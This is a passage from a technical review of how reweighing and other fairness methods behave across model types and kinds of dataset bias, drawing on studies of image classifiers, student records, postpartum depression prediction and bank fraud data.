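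A second task, telling waterbirds from landbirds, gave similar results. Most waterbirds appeared against water and most landbirds against land. With weighting, the best small model misclassified 26.6% of images in its worst combination of bird and background, compared with at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit all the training data. Without weighting, models of every size did badly on the worst combination, so weighting helped only the small ones.

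Sagawa and colleagues explain this by how much a model has to memorize. A small model that relied on the background would get the heavily weighted exceptions wrong, so it learns to recognize the birds. A large model can use the background for most images and memorize the few exceptions, which brings its training error to zero but doesn't help it classify new exceptions.

One study used simulated data with 3,000 examples and varied both the share of examples whose attribute matched their label and how clearly the features showed the attribute compared with the label. The two groups were equal in size, so a 90% share meant base rates of 90% and 10%, and a 50% share meant equal base rates. Large models did worse than small ones on the worst combination of attribute and label only when both properties were high. With equal base rates, large models did better. The failure therefore depends on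 two of the three dataset properties, the base-rate difference and entanglement, although entanglement matters here relative to how well the features predict the label.

These experiments measured errors within each combination of group and label rather than parity, and they weighted all four combinations equally, which differs from how reweighing sets its weights. But the mechanism applies to any positive weights. A developer could reweigh the training data for an image classifier, see perfect parity in the weighted data, and deploy a model that hardly differs from one trained without weights.

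### Regularization, early stopping and subsampling

Regularization can restore some of the effect by preventing an exact fit. A common form, the L2 penalty, discourages large parameters and so stops log-odds from growing without limit. Byrd and Lipton found that it restored part of the weights' influence. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. They had expected this because dropout doesn't penalize large parameters. In a residual network, the weights still had an effect after 1,000 passes, but it disappeared when they removed batch normalization, a step that rescales values inside the network, and they could not say exactly why.

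Regularization makes the weights matter only if the penalty is strong. Zhai and colleagues proved that if a regularized network still fits its training data almost perfectly, its predictions stay close to those of an unweighted, unregularized one. In their digit example, the three methods still converged with a penalty of 0.1. They separated only with a penalty of 10, when the model no longer fitted the training data. Sagawa and colleagues found that stronger regularization reduced worst-combination error in large models but raised average error. Byrd and Lipton object that the strength of the correction then depends on a setting unrelated to the weights. Two developers using identical fairness weights could get different corrections because they chose different penalties.

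Early stopping has the same drawback, since the correction depends on when training ends. The weights' effect lasts much longer in some cases than in others. When Byrd and Lipton trained a language model to recognize paraphrases, the effect of the most extreme weights faded only after about 100 passes through the data. That task usually takes three or four passes, so training of the usual length may end well before the effect fades. But Zhai and colleagues point to large comparisons on realistic tasks in which weighted methods with early stopping did not significantly outperform ordinary training.

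Subsampling deletes examples from overrepresented cells. This changes which points the model has to fit, so its effect doesn't fade. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, removing cats or dogs from the training data changed the network's predictions, and weighting the remaining images to compensate didn't reverse the change. Sagawa and colleagues found that a large model trained on a balanced subset of less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small weighted model trained on all of it, on average and on the worst-performing cell.

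Deletion can discard much of the data. To reproduce reweighing's proportions in the 30%/10% example by deletion alone, a developer would keep all 100 positives in the 10% group but only 400 of its negatives, along with 100 positives and 400 negatives from the other group. This would remove half of the 2,000 people. Deleting 222 positives from the 30% group would also equalize the base rates, but at 10% instead of the original overall rate of 20%. Kamiran and Calders's sampling method discards fewer people because it also duplicates some. But in a model that fits its training data exactly, duplicates have no more influence than weights, so only the deletions would have a lasting effect.

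Another remedy is to change the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that the reported failures in neural networks involved losses that fall off exponentially. If the loss instead falls off as $m^{-\alpha}$, then

$$w\,m^{-\alpha} = \left(\frac{m}{w^{1/\alpha}}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

A weight now divides the log-odds by a constant factor instead of subtracting a constant amount. With $\alpha = 1$, a weight of 2 halves the log-odds however large they become, so the weights continue to affect the boundary. Zhai and colleagues describe such a loss as promising for linear classifiers, along with losses that require larger margins for smaller groups.

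*Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies which weights to use when a developer retrains only the last layer of a trained network and that layer has too few parameters to fit all the examples. This setup resembles the small waterbird models, which also used features from a fixed network. *LiLAW* (2025) describes weights that adapt to each example's difficulty and reports that they brought most differences between sex, race and age groups closer to zero. By Zhai and colleagues' argument, adapting the weights should not matter once a model fits its data exactly, so gains of this kind probably depend on training that stops before that point.

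A neural network doesn't necessarily fit its training data exactly. The one in Ionescu and colleagues' 2026 simulations had about 700 parameters for 7,000 training examples, and reweighing changed its error rates almost as much as it changed those of logistic regression.

### Trees, nearest neighbours and boosting

A decision tree sorts people into leaves by a series of questions and scores each leaf by its share of positives. Reweighting makes it add up weights instead of counting people when it chooses questions and scores leaves. Suppose a leaf contains 4 positives and 6 negatives from the 10% group. Their weighted totals are 8 and 5.3, so the score rises from 40% to 60% and the prediction changes. A leaf that contains only negatives scores zero with any weights. A deeper tree has more such leaves, so the weights have less effect, except through the choice of questions.

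A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a different random sample, so its scores are less extreme than those of a single deep tree, and the weights keep more influence. Boosting builds small trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. In the usual gradient version, a person's influence on the next tree is their weight multiplied by the difference between their label and their current score. That difference shrinks as the fit improves, so adding trees has the same effect as training a neural network for longer. AdaBoost, an older version, adjusts the weights after every round, so the fairness weights are only a starting point. Kamiran and Calders tried AdaBoost with their methods and reported results similar to those for other classifiers, but gave no figures.

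Reweighing affects naive Bayes most directly. For each class, the model multiplies the frequencies of the feature values within that class, treating group membership as one more feature. After reweighing, each group makes up the same share of positives as of negatives, so group membership cancels out of the calculation. The resulting shift in log-odds matches the formula for attribute-aware models, apart from small changes in the other features' contributions.

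A nearest-neighbour model predicts from the labels of the most similar people in the training data. It could weight their votes, but many implementations don't accept a weight for each person. With a single neighbour, weights would have no effect because there is only one vote. Sampling works even when an implementation doesn't accept weights. On census income data, preferential sampling cut the parity gap of a seven-neighbour model from 17.9 points to 0.1.

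Kamiran and Calders concluded that their methods work better with unstable classifiers, which react strongly to small changes in the data. Their controlled evidence came from massaging, which changes some of the training labels. When they increased the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour model from 1 to 19, making it more stable, both the parity gap and accuracy rose. This finding may not apply to reweighting, because a model that fits individual labels closely will reproduce changed labels but may be unaffected by their weights.

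Hastings Blow and colleagues compared five model types on COMPAS and on Adult, the census income data. For several models, the gaps they report at single thresholds changed much more than the bias curves. The table gives the advantaged group's rate of favourable predictions minus the disadvantaged group's, in percentage points.

| Model | Adult, by sex: before | Adult, by sex: after | COMPAS, by race: before | COMPAS, by race: after |
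|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 35.8 | 7.1 | 24.9 | −5.5 |
| Naive Bayes | 33.5 | 8.6 | 24.8 | 17.8 |
| Random forest | 37.8 | 13.9 | 15.4 | −14.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 39.8 | 39.8 | 21.4 | 34.3 |
| Decision tree | 36.1 | 19.1 | 15.2 | 17.7 |

Reweighing narrowed the gap for logistic regression and naive Bayes on both datasets. For the random forest, it narrowed the gap on Adult but reversed it on COMPAS, leaving one almost as large in the opposite direction. The nearest-neighbour results on Adult were identical to four decimal places before and after reweighing, as they would be if the software ignored the weights. On COMPAS the nearest-neighbour gap grew, but probably not because of the weights, since the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positives and on negatives) was 0.6311 whether the data were weighted by race or by sex. Something else, such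 as the decision threshold, must have changed between the runs.

The decision tree's results look best probably because the researchers scored it on labels it had already learned. Its balanced accuracy rose to 100% and its error rates became equal across groups, but weights can't make income or reoffending perfectly predictable. Its remaining gap on Adult, 19.1 points, also fits this explanation because it is almost the same as the 19.5-point difference between men's and women's base rates that Kamiran and Calders measured in the census data.

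## Why recorded base rates differ between groups

Reweighing's weights are calculated from recorded labels, and two groups can have different recorded base rates for three reasons. The groups may really differ, as women and men do in rates of breast cancer. The labels may be systematically wrong for one group (label bias). Or the sample may misrepresent one group (selection bias).

*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each bias. An American health-care algorithm used patients' costs as a label for how ill they were. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The Dutch tax authority trained a fraud model on data that relied heavily on tips from citizens. If people reported foreign nationals more readily than Dutch nationals,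 the data would contain too many cases of fraud by foreigners, even if every record was correct.

The recorded counts in the 30%/10% example fit all three explanations. The last three columns of the table show what a complete and correct record would contain under each one, assuming the 30% group's records are right.

| | Recorded count | Reweighing's weight | True count, real difference | True count, label bias | True count, selection bias |
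|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% group, positive | 300 | 0.67 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 30% group, negative | 700 | 1.14 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| 10% group, positive | 100 | 2.00 | 100 | 300 | 386 |
| 10% group, negative | 900 | 0.89 | 900 | 700 | 900 |
| Right correction | | | None | Relabel 200 people | Weight the 10% group's positives by 3.86 |

Under label bias, 200 positives in the 10% group are wrongly recorded as negatives. Under selection bias, every label is correct, but the sample leaves out 286 of the group's 386 positives. The weights are the same in all three cases because the formula uses only the recorded counts.

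The effect of reweighing on individuals depends on why the recorded base rates differ. Suppose the mislabelling or selection depends only on group and label, and an attribute-aware model learns the weighted probabilities exactly. After reweighing, someone in the 30% group with a true probability of 90% gets a score of 84%. Someone in the 10% group with the same true probability gets 95% if the difference is real, 49% under label bias and 84% under selection bias. The two people get the same score only under selection bias, and that score is slightly below 90% because the weights bring each group to a base rate of 20% instead of the true 30%.

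### What each bias does to probabilities

Favier and colleagues imagine a fair world that satisfies some fairness criterion, and a biasing process that turns it into the recorded data. A good method would recover a model that is accurate in the fair world. Write $P$ for probabilities in that world and $P_D$ for probabilities in the data. If the records miss a fixed share $m_a$ of the positives in group $a$, label bias shrinks every probability in the group by the same factor:

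$$P_D(Y=1\mid x,a) = (1-m_a)\,P(Y=1\mid x,a)$$

Selection bias instead multiplies the odds by a constant $\delta_a$, which shifts everyone in the group by the same amount on the log-odds scale:

$$\text{logit}\,P_D(Y=1\mid x,a) = \text{logit}\,P(Y=1\mid x,a) + \log\delta_a$$

Here $\delta_a$ is the chance that a positive from group $a$ enters the sample, divided by the chance that a negative does. Reweighing also multiplies each group's odds by a constant, so it can undo selection bias. Favier and colleagues show that it does so exactly if both groups have the same base rate in the fair world and selection left the overall rate unchanged. They conclude that anyone who uses reweighing implicitly assumes this kind of selection bias.

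Multiplying the odds by a constant factor can't undo label bias for everyone. In the example, a true probability of 30% in the mislabelled group becomes 10% in the records and 20% after reweighing. A true probability of 90% becomes 30% and then 49%. The people most likely to be positive are still the most underestimated, and a model with a 50% threshold would still classify those at 90% as negative.

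Methods that equalize predictions instead of labels have the opposite strengths. Label bias doesn't change people's features, so a model has the same parity gap in the biased data as in the fair world. If the fair world satisfies parity, a gap of zero is the right target, although the method still has to give positive predictions to the right people. Selection bias changes who is in the data. In the example, the groups have equal rates in the full population, but a perfect model would give positive predictions to 30% of one group and 10% of the other in the biased sample. A method that forced this gap to zero would favour the 10% group. Favier and colleagues prove that the fair model keeps such a gap whenever selection works against only one group, unless the features carry no information about the label in the affected groups.

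The recorded data can sometimes rule out label bias as the only cause of a gap. In one invented dataset, 45 of 63 men and 10 of 37 women have a positive label. All the men with a PhD are positive and all the men with only a bachelor's degree are negative, so random mislabelling can't have affected the men, and their true rate must be the recorded 71%. Two-thirds of the women with a PhD are positive, so at least two-thirds of all the truly positive women must have a positive label. The 10 recorded positives therefore imply at most 15 true positives among the 37 women, or 41%, so label bias alone can't have produced these data from equal true rates. Selection bias can't be ruled out this way, because any recorded gap could arise from equal true rates through some selection process.

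Favier and colleagues' simulations support only part of this theory. As the theory predicts, training a model against an adversary to equalize predictions worked well against label bias and poorly against selection bias. But reweighing with a random forest did worse against selection bias than the theory predicts. They suspect that random forests respond less to weights than other models do.

### Injecting bias into student records

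Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, tested the theory on real student records in which men and women had similar pass rates. Their models predicted who would pass. They used data on 649 students on a Portuguese course, a subset of 532 of those students in which men and women had equal pass rates, and students on two Open University courses. Men made up 82% of the 7,040 students on the science and technology course and 12% of the 7,632 on the social science course. Outside the equalized subset, women's pass rates were 2.5 to 5.7 percentage points higher than men's.

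They treated the original records as fair and then introduced bias affecting male students into the training data. For label bias, they lowered men's scores, added random noise and reapplied the pass mark. For selection bias, they removed men at random, removed mostly low-scoring men ("self-selection"), or removed both men who had passed and women who had failed ("malicious selection"). They tested every model on the original records, and the results below are for random forests.

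Without any mitigation, label bias did much more damage than selection bias. Removing men at random had almost no effect on the larger datasets, in line with the underrepresentation experiment by Ceccon and colleagues. Even self-selection and malicious selection did little harm on the Open University courses unless the bias was extreme. But when Legast and colleagues cut the 17 features to nine less informative ones, the forests relied more on sex and group differences grew. This may be because the formula for selection bias multiplies the odds by a constant, which has little effect on probabilities near 0% or 100%, where informative features put most people.

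The eight mitigation methods were reweighing, massaging, removing sex from the inputs, and five forms of post-processing. Two of the five aim at versions of equalized odds, and the other three are versions of reject-option classification, which changes a model's least certain predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group until a chosen gap closes.

Reweighing worked well against both self-selection and malicious selection. It raised accuracy or kept it close to the level without mitigation, and the parity gap usually stayed near that of a model trained on the original records. The main exceptions came from the small equalized dataset. Reweighing may have worked well partly because selection bias often did little harm. Against label bias, reweighing helped in most cases, but it reduced accuracy when the bias was strong, and several other methods did better.

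Massaging narrowed the group gaps under label bias, and the reject-option method that targeted parity did best when that bias was moderate or strong. Under selection bias, both created unfairness against women. Self-selection leaves too few weak male students in the data, which makes men look better than they are. Massaging and reject-option classification can only change outcomes in men's favour, so they increase this error. Reweighing can correct in either direction because its weights follow the recorded rates. Under malicious selection, outcomes do need to change in men's favour, but massaging and reject-option classification overcorrected because they targeted parity in a biased sample.

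Removing sex from the inputs was among the best methods overall. Passing hardly depended on sex in the original records, so a model lost little accuracy without it. But where men were 82% of the students, label bias affected most of the dataset, and removing sex reduced accuracy.

Legast and colleagues caution that their datasets differ in several respects at once, including group shares and base rates, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of each. Reweighing worked better in their experiments than in the simulations by Favier and colleagues, although both used random forests. One possible reason is that Legast and colleagues limited their trees to six levels, and weights have more effect on shallow trees.

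### Flipped labels and strong proxies

The harm from label bias depends on entanglement. Mislabelling did more harm where proxies were stronger in the comparison of Adult and Folktables, which was part of a larger experiment by Ceccon and colleagues. They changed a share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data, trained attribute-blind models and tested them on unaltered labels. The table gives the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's, averaged over ten runs.

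| Dataset and attribute | sAUC | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Crime, ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin images, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| German Credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
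| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

When every positive label was flipped, the gap grew by 0.27 to 0.47 in the four datasets with an sAUC above 0.9, and by at most 0.19 in the others. On COMPAS and Folktables, the change was not statistically significant. The models had trouble telling the groups apart in those two datasets, so the mislabelling also lowered the advantaged group's true positive rate. The datasets differ in many ways besides entanglement, but the results of removing proxies within Adult and Folktables support the same explanation.

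Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that with 20% of the labels flipped, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data. Doing so narrowed the gap in six of the eight cases, but in most of those six the change was smaller than its standard deviation. The clearest improvement (0.13, for marital status in Adult) came from a dataset where leaving the group out helped a little even without flipping.

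The experiment shows that label bias can do considerable harm even when it accounts for little of the recorded gap. In Adult, 31.3% of men and 11.4% of women have a high income. Flipping a fifth of the women's positive labels lowers their recorded rate to 9.1%, which widens the gap in base rates from 19.9 points to only 22.2, but the gap in true positive rates rises from 0.08 to 0.21. Reweighing would remove the whole 22.2-point gap, because it can't separate the 2.3 points added by the flipped labels from the rest.

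### Postpartum depression

Two studies of postpartum depression used the same weights, although their base-rate gaps ran in opposite directions. *Comparison of Methods to Reduce Bias From Clinical Prediction Models* (Park, Hu and colleagues, 2021) examined records of 573,634 women who gave birth between 2014 and 2018 and had Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. About 55% were White and 38% were Black. After adjustment for risk factors, White women had 2.06 times the odds of clinically recognized postpartum depression and 1.37 times the odds of using mental health services, compared with Black women.

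A logistic regression reproduced this pattern. Reweighing raised the ratio of Black to White women's positive-prediction rates to 0.79, while removing race raised it only to 0.61. Reweighing also changed the difference in true positive rates from −0.19 to 0.02, compared with −0.05 for removing race. *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* reports similar results for predicting the use of mental health services, where reweighing raised the ratio from 0.45 to 0.85, compared with 0.63 for removing race. All the true positive rates count only cases that a clinician had recognized.

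Wong and colleagues, whose hospital screened every patient, used questionnaire cut-offs low enough to catch mild symptoms. Minority patients' odds of screening positive were 1.47 times those of non-Hispanic White patients on one questionnaire and 1.38 times on the other. The models' miss rate was 18.4 percentage points lower for minority patients than for non-Hispanic White patients before reweighing, and 1.8 points higher afterwards.

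The groups differed more in the models' predictions than in their base rates. Odds ratios of 1.38 to 1.47 imply a difference in base rates of at most 10 percentage points, but the rates of positive predictions differed by 23.8 points. The features predicted depression only weakly, and Wong and colleagues had removed negative cases at random from the training data to balance the classes. Both probably left many scores near the threshold, where a small group effect changes many predictions.

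The two studies covered different populations, so the reversed gap does not by itself prove that the Medicaid labels were biased. Comparisons within single populations make that bias more likely. At Wong and colleagues' hospital, White patients were less likely to screen positive but more likely to have had a prescription for psychiatric medication before delivery. Columbia Public Health describes a survey in which 67% of White respondents with depressive symptoms received mental health treatment, compared with 37% of Black and Hispanic respondents. In that survey, diagnoses did not differ significantly by race or ethnicity, so labels based on treatment may be more biased than labels based on diagnosis.

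Recorded rates can also change quickly. *Trends in Postpartum Depression by Race, Ethnicity, and Prepregnancy Body Mass Index* covers 442,308 pregnancies at the health-care provider Kaiser Permanente, where the recorded rate of postpartum depression rose from 9.4% in 2010 to 19.0% in 2021. The increase was 280% among Asian and Pacific Islander women and 140% among Black women, and better screening may explain some of it, according to AONL's *Postpartum depression rates double in past decade*. Weights computed from the 2010 records would differ from weights computed from the 2021 records even if the illness had not become more common.

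An invented example shows how under-screening can reverse the effect of reweighing. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of patients and has a true rate of 20%, while the majority has a rate of 15%. With correct labels, the overall rate is 16%, and reweighing lowers the minority's log-odds by 0.27. If clinicians record only half of the minority's cases, its recorded rate is 10% and the overall rate is 14%, so reweighing raises the minority's log-odds by 0.38. If they record three-quarters of the minority's cases, both groups have a recorded rate of 15%, and reweighing does nothing despite the missing cases.

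Ionescu and colleagues make the same distinction. Every label in their simulations was correct, but they note that reweighing may partly correct the error when a minority's cases go unrecorded. In the example, the correction is partial because reweighing raises the minority's rate only to the recorded average of 14%, not to its true rate of 20%. The weights are designed to equalize the groups' rates, so they can't show that the group with the lower recorded rate has the higher true one.

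In *Preparing for the bedside*, the developers suspected that their hospital's records measured treatment instead of illness. The recorded rate of postpartum depression was 9.8% in 2019, so in some versions of reweighing they used a published estimate of one in seven women. Replacing the overall rate in the weight formula with this figure raises everyone's predicted risk but leaves the difference between the two groups' shifts unchanged. This substitution corrects for cases missing from the whole population, but still assumes that White and non-White patients have equal rates. The developers eventually removed race from the model, which gave the best balance of performance and fairness and answered clinical reviewers' doubts about race as a predictor.

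Universal screening doesn't guarantee correct labels either. Wong and colleagues cite studies in which low-income Black women reported milder symptoms on questionnaires than other women with equivalent diagnoses. Wong and colleagues argue that a hospital can adjust for this by lowering the cut-off, which is easier than reconstructing missing diagnoses.

### Testing on data with the same bias

Developers usually hold back part of their data as a test set, so the test set has the same bias as the training data. If the labels are biased, testing on them can rank a worse model above a better one. In the table of counts, a perfect model would flag all 300 true positives in the mislabelled group. Measured against the recorded labels, 200 of those flags would be false alarms, and the model's accuracy would be 80%. A model that flagged only the 100 recorded positives would score 100%, although it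 missed two-thirds of the true positives.

Legast and colleagues found such reversals when they tested the same models on both biased and original records. When the science and technology course data had label bias, two reject-option methods did best on the original labels but looked poor on the biased ones. Massaging, removing sex as a feature, and one of the equalized-odds methods looked good on the biased labels but were much less accurate on the original ones.

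Malicious selection on the same course made the test results misleading in another way. On the original records, reweighing improved both accuracy and parity. On the biased test set, it appeared to reduce accuracy and leave the parity gap unchanged, because fair predictions produce a gap when the sample contains too few successful men. Massaging appeared to close the gap on the biased test set, but it disadvantaged women on the original records. A developer who relied on the biased test set would have rejected reweighing, even though it was the better method.

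Label bias distorts accuracy and error rates but not the parity gap, which doesn't use the labels. Legast and colleagues found that selection bias distorted all five measures they examined, though usually less than label bias did where it had an effect. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that papers often acknowledge possible label bias but rarely measure it. It proposes detecting bias in human decisions by adapting signal detection theory, a method from psychology. This approach requires correct labels for at least some cases.

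### Whether fairness costs accuracy

Favier and colleagues and Legast and colleagues argue that a fairer model is not always less accurate. Many studies report this trade-off, but they usually measure accuracy against the same labels that the researchers suspect are biased. The predictions of a model that corrects for label bias will differ from the biased labels, and each difference counts as an error. When Legast and colleagues tested on the original student records, several methods improved both accuracy and fairness.

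That agreement is possible because they chose datasets in which men and women had nearly equal pass rates, so the most accurate predictions also come close to parity. If the base rates really differ, accuracy and parity conflict even with perfect labels, as in the loan example. In the label-bias column of the table of counts, by contrast, a perfect model gives positive predictions to 300 people in each group of 1,000, so it achieves parity without losing accuracy.

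Even when groups have equal true base rates, a particular method may not avoid the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. In the student data, one post-processing method enforced equalized odds using the biased labels instead of the original ones. This sometimes narrowed the group gaps, but when it did, accuracy on the original records usually fell.

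## Experiments that change one dataset property at a time

Real datasets rarely differ in only one property, and redefining a dataset's groups usually changes several at once. In the bank-account fraud data, Jesus and colleagues report that older applicants make up 23% of the records and have a fraud rate of 1.8%, while Yalcin and colleagues' counts give 4% and 3.5%. Both papers divide applicants at age 50, but the data record age in bands, so they probably place one band on different sides of the line, which changes both the group's size and its base rate. Reweighing would multiply older applicants' odds of fraud by 0.61 with Jesus and colleagues' figures, compared with 0.31 with Yalcin and colleagues' figures.

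To isolate a cause, researchers can assign real records to invented groups, remove or relabel records, or generate entire datasets. *FairSelect* (2026) uses synthetic datasets for clinical prediction, each containing one kind of bias. Such a test can show that a method corrects the bias it targets, but not how often that bias occurs alone in real data.

### Synthetic groups in real fraud data

In *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) used more than 500,000 applications to open an account at a large European bank, about 1% of which were fraudulent. They added a column that assigned each applicant to group A or B, and controlled how that column related to fraud and to two other synthetic features.

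For each condition, the researchers generated the synthetic columns ten times. They trained six kinds of model, with 50 settings each, on the first six months of applications and tested them on the last two. They set each model's threshold so that it flagged 5% of honest applicants overall. The results are for the models that caught the most fraud in each version.

| Difference between the groups | Group A's error rates compared with group B's |
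|---|---|
| Size only: A has 50%, 90% or 99% of applicants | Equal on average, but with large variation when sizes are very unequal |
| Fraud rate: A's is two or four times B's | Higher false positive rate, lower false negative rate |
| Features: two of them reveal fraud better in B | Both rates higher |
| Labels: honest applicants in A recorded as frauds until A's rate is twice B's | Higher false positive rate |
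| Labels: A's true fraud rate is twice B's, but frauds in A recorded as honest until the rates match | Both rates roughly equal |

Some of the variation and apparent unfairness in the first row must be measurement noise. A group with 1% of the applicants has about 5,000 people and 50 frauds, but only about a dozen of those frauds are in the two test months. If a model catches half of that dozen, the standard error of its false negative rate is 14 percentage points. A model that doesn't receive the group column can't treat the groups differently in this condition, because nothing else in the data shows which group an applicant belongs to.

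*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) found a similar problem in experiments that varied base rates on several datasets. Results usually varied less between repeated training runs than between methods. But on Communities and Crime, which had only 400 test rows, the two kinds of variation were about equally large for some fairness measures.

When the groups differed only in their fraud rates, either of two simple changes balanced the error rates: withholding the group column from the model, or equalizing the fraud rates in the training data. This follows from how the experiment assigned groups. Membership depended only on whether an application was fraudulent, so the other features $x$ had the same distribution in both groups among frauds, and also among honest applicants. An attribute-aware model that learns the true probabilities then gives an applicant in group $s$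 the odds

$$\frac{p_s}{1-p_s}\cdot\frac{P(x\mid Y=1)}{P(x\mid Y=0)}$$

where $p_s$ is the group's fraud rate. Only the first factor depends on the group. Reweighing replaces it with the overall odds of fraud, and so does withholding the group column, so both lead to the same model. With the same scores for the same features, the two groups have equal error rates.

This result shows what reweighing can do in the ideal case for an attribute-aware model, where the groups differ only in base rate. Even then, a small parity gap remains, as it must when error rates are equal and base rates are not. Real attributes usually have proxies, so the result doesn't show that withholding sex or race will balance error rates.

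Simple pre-processing failed when the groups had equal sizes and equal fraud rates but two features predicted fraud better in group B. Reweighing and other methods of equalizing fraud rates had nothing to correct, and withholding the group column widened the gap in false positive rates.

An invented example suggests why. Suppose 10% of applications in each group are fraudulent. In group B, 80% of fraudulent applications and 5% of honest ones come with a suspicious email address. In group A, 20% of both do, so the address doesn't help predict fraud there. A model trained without the group attribute would estimate a 31% chance of fraud for applications with a suspicious address and 6% for the rest. If the bank rejects everyone with a suspicious address, it turns away 20% of honest applicants in group A and 5% in group B. An attribute-aware model could learn to ignore the address in group A.

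The model also affected fairness. Random forests were the fairest when group membership was linked directly to fraud, but the least fair and most erratic when it was linked through the two features. Logistic regression was the only model whose false positive rates were more balanced when the groups differed in fraud rate than when they differed in the features.

The last two rows of the table show that wrong labels can create a gap or close one. False fraud labels in group A raised its recorded fraud rate and made the model's information about the group less accurate, which harmed its honest applicants in two ways. Hiding real frauds in A equalized the rates, much as massaging does. Pombal and colleagues measured both outcomes against the correct labels.

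### The Bank Account Fraud datasets

The bank could not publish its records, so Jesus and colleagues trained a generative model on a version with added noise and used the model to generate synthetic applications. The suite has six datasets, each with a million applications and 30 features. Its variants use the same classification of biases as Pombal and colleagues' experiments, but the protected attribute is the applicant's age, which keeps its relationships to the other features.

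| Dataset | Group shares | Fraud rates, in the same order | Extra features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77%, 23% | 0.9%, 1.8% | None |
| Variant I | 90%, 10% | 1.1%, 1.1% | None |
| Variant II | 50%, 50% | 0.4%, 1.9% | None |
| Variant III | 50%, 50% | 1.1%, 1.1% | Two that reveal fraud better in the first group |
| Variant IV | 50%, 50% | 0.3%, 1.7% in training; 1.5%, 1.5% in testing | None |
| Variant V | 50%, 50% | 1.1%, 1.1% | As in Variant III, but useful only in training |

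Jesus and colleagues trained 100 gradient-boosting models on each dataset, without any fairness method. On the base dataset, the models that caught the most fraud flagged honest older applicants more than three times as often as honest younger ones. The difference in fraud rates explains only part of this gap, because under Chouldechova's relation it would make the false positive rate only about twice as high for older applicants if both groups had equal precision and false negative rates.

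Many models were fairer on Variant I, where the fraud rates are equal, than on the base dataset, although the results varied more. This fits the experiments with synthetic groups. But models were about as unfair on Variant II as on the base dataset, even though one group's fraud rate is almost five times the other's in Variant II and only twice in the base dataset. Jesus and colleagues call this surprising. Both variants change a second property as well, because Variant I shrinks the minority and Variant II makes the groups equal in size.

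Variants II and IV make a cleaner comparison, because they differ mainly in the test months. Models caught less fraud on Variant IV, where the gap in fraud rates disappears after training. The drop was much larger from Variant III to Variant V, because fraudsters in Variant V in effect stop leaving the traces that the model learned to use. Fairness did not improve as detection fell.

Reweighing would change nothing in Variants I, III and V, where the fraud rates are equal, so the suite would test it on only some of these problems. Variant IV suits the method best because its training data have a difference in fraud rates that the test data don't, which resembles the selection bias that reweighing can undo. The models that did best on the base dataset were not always the best on the variants, so a developer who chose a model using the base data could choose badly for the variants.

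### Removing a group from the training data

Ceccon and colleagues tested the effect of group size by removing records of real people. They removed 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% of the disadvantaged group from the training and validation data and left the test data unchanged. As in their experiment with flipped labels, the models are logistic regressions, except for neural networks on the two image datasets, and the table gives the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's.

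| Dataset and attribute | None removed | 20% removed | 80% removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Crime, ethnicity | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Folktables, race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| German Credit, age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| NIH chest X-rays, sex | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
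| Fitzpatrick17k skin images, skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Removing 80% of the group changed the gap by no more than 0.03 in any row, which is consistent with Legast and colleagues' results for students removed at random. But on German Credit, the gap had a standard deviation of 0.13 across runs before any removal, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect there.

Removing a group completely from the training data made a clear difference in three cases. In Adult, leaving out women lowered their true positive rate from 0.53 to 0.41, while men's stayed at about 0.61. With random forests, the gap between men and women grew more, from 0.10 to 0.30. One possible reason is that Adult records married men as husbands and married women as wives, so a model trained only on men learns nothing about wives. The gap on chest X-rays also grew, but by much less.

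For marital status, removing the disadvantaged group (unmarried people) from the training data narrowed the gap from 0.36 to 0.29 with logistic regression and from 0.31 to 0.16 with random forests. Only 7% of unmarried people have a high income, compared with 45% of married people. A model trained without unmarried people can't learn to score them lower through proxies, so it correctly identifies more of those with high incomes. Deleting a group therefore removes the base-rate difference from the training data as well as changing the group's size, and these two effects can work against each other.

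Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the fairness literature overstates the importance of representation in training data, but they warn against using their results to justify neglecting it. They suggest that when reliable data on a disadvantaged group are scarce, developers should use them first for testing. Developers need the group's records to measure a model's errors on that group, even if the model may be able to train without them.

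### When a small share does cause harm

Other experiments found that representation matters more. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2021) trained networks to tell even digits from odd ones in a modified version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The protected attribute was the background colour, blue or red. They reduced the share of blue images in the training data from 50% to 10%, 1% and 0.1%, by the same amount for even and odd digits, so base rates stayed equal. The test data were always balanced.

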